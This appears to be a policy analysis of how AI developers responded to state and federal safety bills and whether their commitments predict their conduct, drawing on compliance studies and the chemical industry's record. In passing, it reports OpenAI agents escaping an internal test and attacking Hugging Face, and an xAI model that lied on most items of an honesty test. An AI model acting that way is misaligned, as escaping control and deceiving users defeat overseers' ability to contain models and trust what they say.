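| Massachusetts Senate proposal (2026) | Independent evaluation of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, plus a yearly compliance review | Public findings, which the state can't use to halt development | Senate passed it in July; it still needed the House and governor in August |
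| California SB 813 (2026) | The state designates qualified assessors of AI risk | Applies to assessors | Passed the legislature; went to Newsom in September |
| California AB 1405 (2026) | AI auditors register and meet standards of independence | Applies to auditors | Passed the legislature; went to Newsom in September |

Legislators weakened some of these bills before passing them. New York legislators removed an outside evaluation requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. A developer that opposed SB 53 that August was therefore opposing a stricter bill than the one Newsom signed.

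The next table shows how four developers responded. A November 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute covers the first four proposals, and later reports and company statements cover the rest.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No position listed | Lobbied against strict duties for general models | Opposed treating general models as high-risk | Lobbied against strict duties |
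| SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then cautiously approved | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Took no public stance on the bill; asked for other ways to comply | Trade group opposed | No public stance |
| RAISE Act | No position listed | Later said it had supported it | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed |
| SB 315 | Testified in support | Testified in support | Trade group opposed | Not known |
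| Massachusetts | Supported | Opposed the 120-day evaluations; supported audits | Disagreed with Anthropic | Not known |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not known | Endorsed after they passed | Not known | Not known |

xAI took no public stance on most of these, although Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in a social media post.

Much of what looks like a long run of refusals by Google comes from trade groups. One of them, Chamber of Progress, also has Apple as a member. Its chief executive said that SB 315 would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors under a regime that was "all liability and no standards", according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. A group's position is weaker evidence about Google than a letter from Google. Google and Meta did write to the sponsor of SB 1047 with their concerns, ThePrint reported. Google has also argued that state rules fragment regulation, which could explain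 most of its refusals, so an observer should count them as two or three pieces of evidence at most.

### Anthropic's support for state laws

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if legislators removed or changed three kinds of provision, including broad powers to enforce the law before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. The company believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but it was not certain.

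On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, to oppose it. This is the best-controlled comparison in the series because the two companies were responding to the same text at the same time, so changes in the bill or the political climate cannot explain why they disagreed.

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), argued that Anthropic had named specific concerns, asked for changes and then accepted the result, while OpenAI had offered excuses. They disliked some of Anthropic's amendments, but specific requests are useful to a proposer because they make an objection testable. Anthropic changed its position after legislators met about half of its demands, which an insincere objector would have had reason to avoid doing.

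Suppose 60 per cent of willing developers and 10 per cent of unwilling ones would have sent Anthropic's August letter. The letter then raises the probability that Anthropic is willing from 0.3 to 0.72. But the bill was close to passing, and an unwilling developer might have offered mild approval in exchange for amendments that made the law less burdensome. If 30 per cent of unwilling developers would have sent the letter, the probability rises only to 0.46.

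Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 a year later was warmer but less informative. Anthropic (2025) still preferred federal rules but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. SB 53 had no shutdown requirement, and legislators were dropping its audits around that time. A developer that could accept SB 1047 could almost certainly accept SB 53, so Anthropic's endorsement adds little evidence of its tolerance for constraints beyond its earlier acceptance of SB 1047. Illinois's SB 315 was also easy for Anthropic to support. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state government relations, said that the law's requirements mirrored testing that leading companies already did voluntarily.

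The Massachusetts proposal would go further by having outside evaluators judge a model's dangers for themselves instead of checking whether the developer had followed its own guidelines (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). They would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

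A few weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had proposed milder requirements in its Advanced AI Framework. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. The Massachusetts evaluations would take place about three times a year. A company that supports a stricter version of its own proposal is unlikely to be using the proposal only to head off regulation.

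There are two reasons for caution in interpreting Anthropic's support for the rules. First, the evaluators' findings could embarrass Anthropic, but the state could not use them to stop the company. Second, the rules were a small part of a large spending bill that was not yet final. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) also lists zoning reform and scooter safety, and Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that the package still faced negotiations with the House. Governor Maura Healey had left the AI rules out of her own version. Supporting them at that stage carried less risk than it would have just before a final vote.

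But Anthropic stayed interested in the proposal. In October the proposal's sponsor, Barry Finegold, spoke on a stage that carried Anthropic's logo. He argued that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in. Moberg (2026) covered the event in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*.

### OpenAI's reversals

OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, when it was a general idea with no bill attached. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company lobbied European officials that same year to weaken the AI Act, arguing that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for a particular use. Supporting licences for future models is compatible with seeking an exemption for current ones, but together these positions suggest that OpenAI was much less willing to accept rules that would bind it immediately than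 Altman's testimony implied.

In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, OpenAI argued for federal rules. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* quotes Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Preferring federal law is a coherent reason to oppose a state bill, but it was also a convenient one because Congress was not close to passing a comparable law.

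In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed either the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. The European code contains detailed commitments, but the federal agreements were voluntary. Under this proposal, a developer could have met California's requirements by signing only a federal agreement, which would have left the state little to enforce.

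OpenAI took no public position on SB 53, so observers have to judge its stance from its other actions. Fortune (2025) reported an allegation by Nathan Calvin, of the small nonprofit Encode, that OpenAI had tried to weaken the bill's requirements. Calvin was in a dispute with the company at the time, but the letter to Newsom supports his main claim.

OpenAI's position then changed quickly. In May 2026 it testified for Illinois's SB 315, which required the outside audits that California had dropped. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). In August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to tighten cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks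 for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, admitted in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that it had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also called for Congress to pass mandatory national regulation before it adjourned.

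OpenAI conceded less by endorsing these four bills than it might appear. All four had already passed the legislature when it endorsed them. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the organisations that assess and audit AI, and AB 1864 puts duties on companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots, would directly constrain products like OpenAI's. Still, a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to help the state build a profession of qualified auditors.

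Lehane also wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53, which at best describes its attitude after the bill became law. His claim about Massachusetts was also carefully worded. He wrote that OpenAI had supported "independent audits" in the legislation under consideration, but it had not supported the evaluations every 120 days. In August, Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, had compared the Illinois audits to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations were more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also argued that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worried legislators.

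Fowler's comparison is a fair description of the difference, and it shows quite precisely what OpenAI was willing to accept. In 2026 the company would accept a law that required outsiders to check whether it followed its own rules, but it resisted one that required outsiders to decide, several times a year, whether its models were dangerous. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* shows that Google took the same position.

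### Who could order a shutdown

Newsom had invited submissions in an executive order, and those that Anthropic and OpenAI sent to California in October show the same difference. Both companies wanted independent assessment, wider incident reporting and some way to stop a dangerous system. The details come from *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*.

In its submission of 15 October, Anthropic proposed giving evaluators access to a developer's internal information and most capable models. The state would manage a common fund to pay evaluators, so that no company would pay its own. Risk reports would come out at least every six months and cover internal models much more capable than the public ones. Anthropic also wanted "circuit breakers" that could cut off a single agent, a customer or a whole model. Under the proposal, the attorney general could ask a court to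 suspend a model's deployment, internal use and further development.

OpenAI's letter of 20 October separated two kinds of review. Auditors would check once a year whether a company followed its published rules and the law. Technical assessors would examine the evidence for a model's safety, but only when serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use. This would avoid the fixed 120-day schedule that OpenAI disliked in Massachusetts. It would also give considerable power to whoever decides that a risk has become serious. If the developer decides, the assessment is a much weaker external constraint.

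OpenAI's proposal for emergency shutdown mechanisms is a notable change because the company opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, as NDTV reported in 2024. CSIS found that this requirement had since lost support and that none of the newer state bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contained it. OpenAI therefore revived an idea that legislators had largely abandoned, when it could have left the subject alone. Its version is more flexible than SB 1047's because a developer would not always have to shut down the whole model. OpenAI also pointed out that a developer can't always switch off copies that other people run on their own machines.

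Newsom's officials published their recommendations on 18 November. According to Varona (2026), the recommendations covered safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and the state's response to emergencies. When California turns these into a bill, it can offer both companies the same court procedure and see which accepts it.

### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

Anthropic was also writing a bill for Congress, and its draft leaked in October. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company had to defend itself.

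Anthropic's draft bill would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

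The draft would give the government only a narrow power to block a model. The government could use it only if it could foresee a catastrophe in the near future that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and every other federal agency would be barred from suspending a model.

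Senators were considering a plan under which the government could block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to court first. If a judge takes three weeks to decide, the model stays off the market for those weeks under the Senate plan, but stays in use under Anthropic's draft unless the court grants a faster order.

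Anthropic had an interest in limiting which agencies could act, because a federal export control directive in June had led it to suspend two of its models. A rule that only a judge could suspend a model might have prevented a repeat. Anthropic therefore had a selfish reason to want the clause, but a company willing to accept constraints could also want protection from an administration that might use those constraints against a political opponent.

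The draft would also override, or pre-empt, some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had opposed federal attempts to pre-empt state AI laws in 2025. In its June framework, it said Congress should override state law only if the federal regime matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework, and then only for the functions that the federal law took over.

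The draft is less of a reversal than it looks. It would override the kinds of state law that the framework had named as candidates for pre-emption. The framework had also listed court enforcement as an option and said that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. But the framework had discussed letting an agency act against a developer whose evaluator lacked independence or enough access, while the blocking power in Baker Botts' summary requires an imminent catastrophe. The June condition was that pre-emption come in exchange for the strongest measures, so a draft that overrides state laws but takes the lighter option on enforcement doesn't clearly meet it.

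The federal draft contrasts more sharply with Anthropic's California submission. In the same month, Anthropic proposed letting California suspend a model's further development and circulated a federal bill that, according to Baker Botts, covers only release and use. If passed, the bill would also have replaced at least some of the evaluation and reporting duties that Anthropic was asking California to adopt. The company could answer that it wanted state rules only until there were federal ones. But people who had heard Anthropic praise Massachusetts for the strongest law in the country had reason to be surprised.

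The leaked draft is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it for members of Congress, not for a public audience that rewards willingness to accept constraints. But it was an early text, and a developer in a negotiation has a reason to understate what it would tolerate. The draft is therefore best read as evidence that Anthropic would accept at least these constraints in a federal law, and its position in California suggests that it would accept more.

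### Why the positions changed

There are six plausible explanations for these changes, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tolerance | The developer backs stricter duties that bind it | OpenAI proposed mandatory shutdown mechanisms | OpenAI opposed the 120-day evaluations |
| New evidence of danger | Positions change soon after an incident, on the matters it exposed | OpenAI asked for monitoring during training after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI backed SB 315 two months before the attack |
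| Weaker bills | Support rises as duties become milder | Anthropic was warmer about SB 53 than SB 1047 | OpenAI backed SB 315, which is stricter than SB 53 |
| A wish to override state laws | The developer backs matching state laws and federal pre-emption | OpenAI preferred the Illinois model everywhere | OpenAI asked California to go beyond other states |
| Raising rivals' costs | The developer backs expensive duties that cover smaller firms | Large companies already have the staff and systems | Both companies would exempt small firms |
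| A stricter Congress | The developer wants a federal law before January 2027 | OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned | Both companies still wanted a law after the elections |

The explanation that companies supported later bills because they were weaker accounts for Anthropic's response in 2025 but little else. It fits the companies' responses while bills were getting milder, from SB 1047 to SB 53. The Illinois bill was stricter than SB 53, and the Massachusetts bill was stricter still. Anthropic supported both, while OpenAI supported only the Illinois bill.

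OpenAI's own explanation is that it had new evidence. This fits the August request closely, because the agents had escaped during an internal test and OpenAI asked for a law about internal tests. New evidence can explain the testimony in Illinois in May only if it includes earlier events. One possibility is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities led even the Trump administration to consider reviewing models before release that spring. OpenAI still criticised the evaluations in Massachusetts in the same week that it asked California for stricter rules, so the attack seems to have changed its view of only some duties.

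The override explanation fits the Illinois testimony best. Under the strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism", states converge on common safeguards and Congress eventually writes them into national law. A company following this strategy would support a state law that resembles the others and oppose one that differs, even if it could comply with both. OpenAI did this in Illinois and Massachusetts. Fowler said that inconsistency creates confusion without making anything safer.

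A rough calculation shows how the two best observations favor different explanations. Suppose an observer starts by giving equal probability to higher tolerance, new evidence from the July attack, and a wish for uniform rules. Suppose also that these explanations would lead OpenAI to support Illinois and oppose Massachusetts with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, respectively. Observing that pattern raises the probability of the wish for uniform rules from 0.33 to 0.67. If they would lead OpenAI to ask California for stricter rules than other states had with probabilities 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, the August request lowers it to 0.44, leaving higher tolerance at about 0.30 and new evidence at about 0.26. These motives can coexist, so the observer shouldn't expect any one of them to explain all of OpenAI's behavior.

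Raising rivals' costs is the form of regulatory capture that critics mention most. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals for California could create a "moat" around established developers. A $20 million annual compliance programme would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a firm that earns $500 million, but 0.1 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion.

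But the firm with $500 million is roughly the smallest that these laws cover. Legislators raised SB 53's threshold from the original $100 million. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have fought that change and argued for wide coverage. OpenAI instead asked California in 2025 to spare small developers, and Anthropic's framework has a $500 million revenue threshold alongside a spending test. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups, still complained that the Illinois audits would force them to spend scarce capital on lawyers. His worry makes sense if legislators later lower the thresholds, as Kimura also suggested they might.

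A subtler version concerns rivalry among the large developers. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has outside evaluators in its offices, so frequent evaluations would probably disrupt it less than OpenAI or Google. Both this version and the hypothesis that Anthropic is more willing to accept constraints predict that it will support requirements it already meets. Their predictions differ only for duties that Anthropic has not yet adopted. The 120-day schedule is a small example, and the court-ordered suspension of further development in its California submission is a larger one.

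The last explanation depends on what the companies expected from the November elections. In late August, Fortune reported a forecast that gave Democrats a 78 per cent chance of winning the Senate. A developer that feared the Democrats would have wanted a moderate federal law while Republicans still controlled Congress, especially one that overrode stricter state laws. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Senate plan would have overridden stricter state laws. It also reports that President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, so companies could support such rules with little risk of having to follow them.

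Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Unless Trump drops his opposition, a strict federal bill would therefore need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. This makes a stricter Congress less of a threat to developers than it first appears.

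The states may matter more. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and a governor who wants to copy Massachusetts doesn't need Trump's signature. The elections therefore made federal pre-emption more valuable to any developer that fears strict state laws. Both companies called for federal legislation at the end of November, but an observer can't tell from those calls whether they wanted pre-emption or sincerely wanted regulation.

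On 16 September, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked the Senate for minimum federal standards that would leave states free to go further. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reportedly rewriting her FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

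A developer that mainly wants a safer industry should accept the new version almost as readily as the old one, while one that mainly wants to escape Massachusetts law should lose interest. If 80 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would endorse it, an endorsement would multiply the odds of the safety motive by 4. As of late November, the bipartisan proposals for mandatory rules had not become law, as Tam notes, so neither company had yet had to choose.

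### Campaign money

Political spending is a useful check on companies' stated positions because a company can endorse a bill and also pay to defeat the legislator who wrote it. The largest early effort was Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

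Federal filings for 2025 show that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future. They gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta was funding its own groups, mostly in state elections. These sums date from nine months or more before the vote, so they are better evidence of the companies' plans than of the whole campaign.

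Anthropic's donation was a real cost and is consistent with its public position on state laws. The money went toward electing people who would pass laws that bind Anthropic. A developer with a low tolerance for external constraints would have no reason to fund this unless it expected those laws to hurt its rivals more.

Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it supported the RAISE Act, because the company's president helped pay for a campaign against the law's author. The money was his and his wife's, so it is mainly evidence about one powerful executive and only secondarily about OpenAI. It also came before the company's change of course in 2026. But he is one of the people who would have to agree before OpenAI accepted a strict law, and a $25 million donation is stronger evidence than an endorsement because it costs more. His donations after September 2026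 would be better evidence of whether the change of course was real, since by then OpenAI was asking for the kind of state laws that Leading the Future was set up to resist.

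## Whether acceptance predicts conduct

Signatures, endorsements and donations matter to a proposer mainly because they might predict what a developer will do later. The worked examples so far have used invented probabilities for how willing and unwilling developers behave. Measuring those probabilities would require a record of which companies accepted each proposal and what every company did afterward. Researchers have compiled partial records for the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and much better ones for the chemical industry.

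### What a fair test requires

The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. To test whether signing predicts conduct, an observer should write down, before the deadline, how likely each company is to hire one on time. Better still, before a company answers a proposal, the observer should write down how likely it is to do what the proposal asks if it accepts and how likely if it refuses.

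The observer also has to decide in advance what counts as compliance. A company might count a consulting firm it already employs as its auditor, or decline to name the auditor at all. People still disagree about whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise of employee-like access, partly because nobody had defined "employee-like access" when he made it. The observer should judge conduct against the promise as originally made. Otherwise, a company that later drops a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, would look fully compliant.

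A fair test also needs a comparison with developers that didn't sign the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon. If those two hire similar auditors by the same date, signing didn't predict conduct, even if all six signatories comply.

Finally, the observer needs a way to score the forecasts. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form it is:

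Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose three developers accept a proposal and two refuse it. One forecaster trusts their answers and assigns a 0.9 probability of compliance to each developer that accepted and 0.2 to each that refused. Another ignores their answers and assigns 0.6 to all five.

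| Developer | Answer | Complied | Trusting forecaster's squared error | Other forecaster's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| B | Accepted | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| C | Accepted | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| D | Refused | Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| E | Refused | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The trusting forecaster did worse, although the developers that accepted did comply more often. A forecaster who predicted 0.7 for those that accepted and 0.5 for those that refused would have scored 0.234, slightly better than the one who ignored the answers. In this example, the answers therefore helped a little in predicting compliance, but much less than the trusting forecaster assumed.

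### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well all 16 companies kept the commitments.

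The commitments were too loosely worded to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that quote the White House text. One indicator was whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

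OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43 and Scale AI 40. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI all scored 37, and Apple came last with 13. The average was 53 per cent.

The next table gives the percentage of indicators met under each commitment, for all 16 companies and for four of the main developers.

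| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Report publicly on models | 64 | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 |
| Research risks to society | 55 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Share information about risks | 53 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Attack their own models to find flaws | 35 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
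| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Protect model weights | 23 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 0 |

The score for labelling is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. Ten companies scored nothing for protecting their weights. (The paper's abstract gives a lower average for this commitment, 17 per cent, apparently because it scores Palantir differently.)

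All of these figures measure what companies disclosed. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep their defences secret. The method can also score companies too highly. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

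Companies could remove much of this uncertainty. AI Lab Watch recommends that a lab announce each good action it takes and, where relevant, demonstrate it. Wang and colleagues praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page makes it easier to tell whether a company has failed to keep a commitment or just hasn't reported keeping it, but the page is still the company's own account.

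The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Signing early may not indicate willingness. Inflection signed in July but scored 37 per cent, below the September average, although it is an unusual case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. The other six July signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the trade association of the leading developers, so the gap may have more to do with being a large frontier developer than with signing early.

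The study contains no forecast from 2023, but a forecaster who took the signatures at face value might have given every indicator a 0.9 chance of being met. The companies met 256 of the 480 and missed 224, so that forecaster's Brier score would have been (256 × 0.01 + 224 × 0.81) / 480, or 0.38. Giving every indicator a 0.5 chance would have earned a better score of 0.25. Unseen compliance could change this result, but only if it occurred in more than 80 of the 224 cases counted as missed.

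This calculation doesn't show whether signing made any difference, because the researchers scored only companies that signed. Some of the successes would surely have happened anyway. For example, all 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which a company selling a model wants people to know.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promises from Seoul are easier to test because one of them had a deadline and a visible result. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before a summit in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's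 risks below those thresholds.

By December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats all eight as failures, which makes the compliance rate 60 per cent. If IBM's and Samsung's documents count, the rate is 70 per cent.

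Whether a developer kept a commitment also depends on how late and incomplete work is counted. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months late. The article is based on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks how AI companies change or break their safety policies. xAI passed if the test was to publish something by the deadline, but failed if the test was to publish usable thresholds.

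Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before the summit. Anyone who knew this could have predicted their compliance without checking whether they had signed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, which allows a small comparison between companies that signed in Seoul and companies that never signed. Five of the seven signatories have published a framework, while Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have not. Neither of the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, has published one.

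Neither of the two companies that didn't sign has published a framework, but this is weak evidence that signing matters. Four of the nine companies lack a framework, so there is a one-in-six chance that two picked at random would both lack one. A company's home country fits the record better than whether it signed. None of the three Chinese companies has published a framework, while five of the other six have.

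### Whether developers follow their frameworks

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company could score 54 per cent by matching the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion.

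These grades rate companies' promises, but they still bear on conduct because phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Thresholds for intolerable risk were central to the Seoul promise, so a strict judge would probably find that several of the 12 companies METR lists as having published did not keep it.

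Gallagher describes several cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a company arguably broke its own rules. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

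The same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations covered the update, and later that Google had carried out additional ones.

xAI's case is the clearest, because the framework contained a number and the model exceeded it. The other two turn on how to read a sentence, and no independent body could rule on the meaning before the models went out. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies follow their frameworks. They do show that the companies' own readings of unclear rules tended to favour release.

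The latest independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026 with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute concluded that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not reliably predict their safety practices. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

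The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it is not neutral, although it left the grading to the panel. The index also predates the training pauses and evaluator agreements of late 2026. Its indicators include whether a company has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, so companies may get better grades simply for accepting proposals. A researcher testing whether acceptance predicts conduct would have to remove those indicators first. Even with them included, Mistral, which signed both, came last, and Alibaba, which did not sign in Seoul, finished ahead of xAI.

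### The chemical industry's record

Whether acceptance predicts conduct is much easier to test in industries with more companies and better measurements. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell sharply over the decade. In 1989 the main American trade association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress, with no outside checks required. The association never expelled a member for falling short.

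In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government to follow 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size, sector and year. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, which left plenty of non-members for comparison.

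Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme slowed its members' cleanup, but they are more confident that it didn't speed it up. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

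Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Without non-members for comparison, it would have been easy to credit the programme with that improvement.

By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme by replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, together with impartial checks on compliance.

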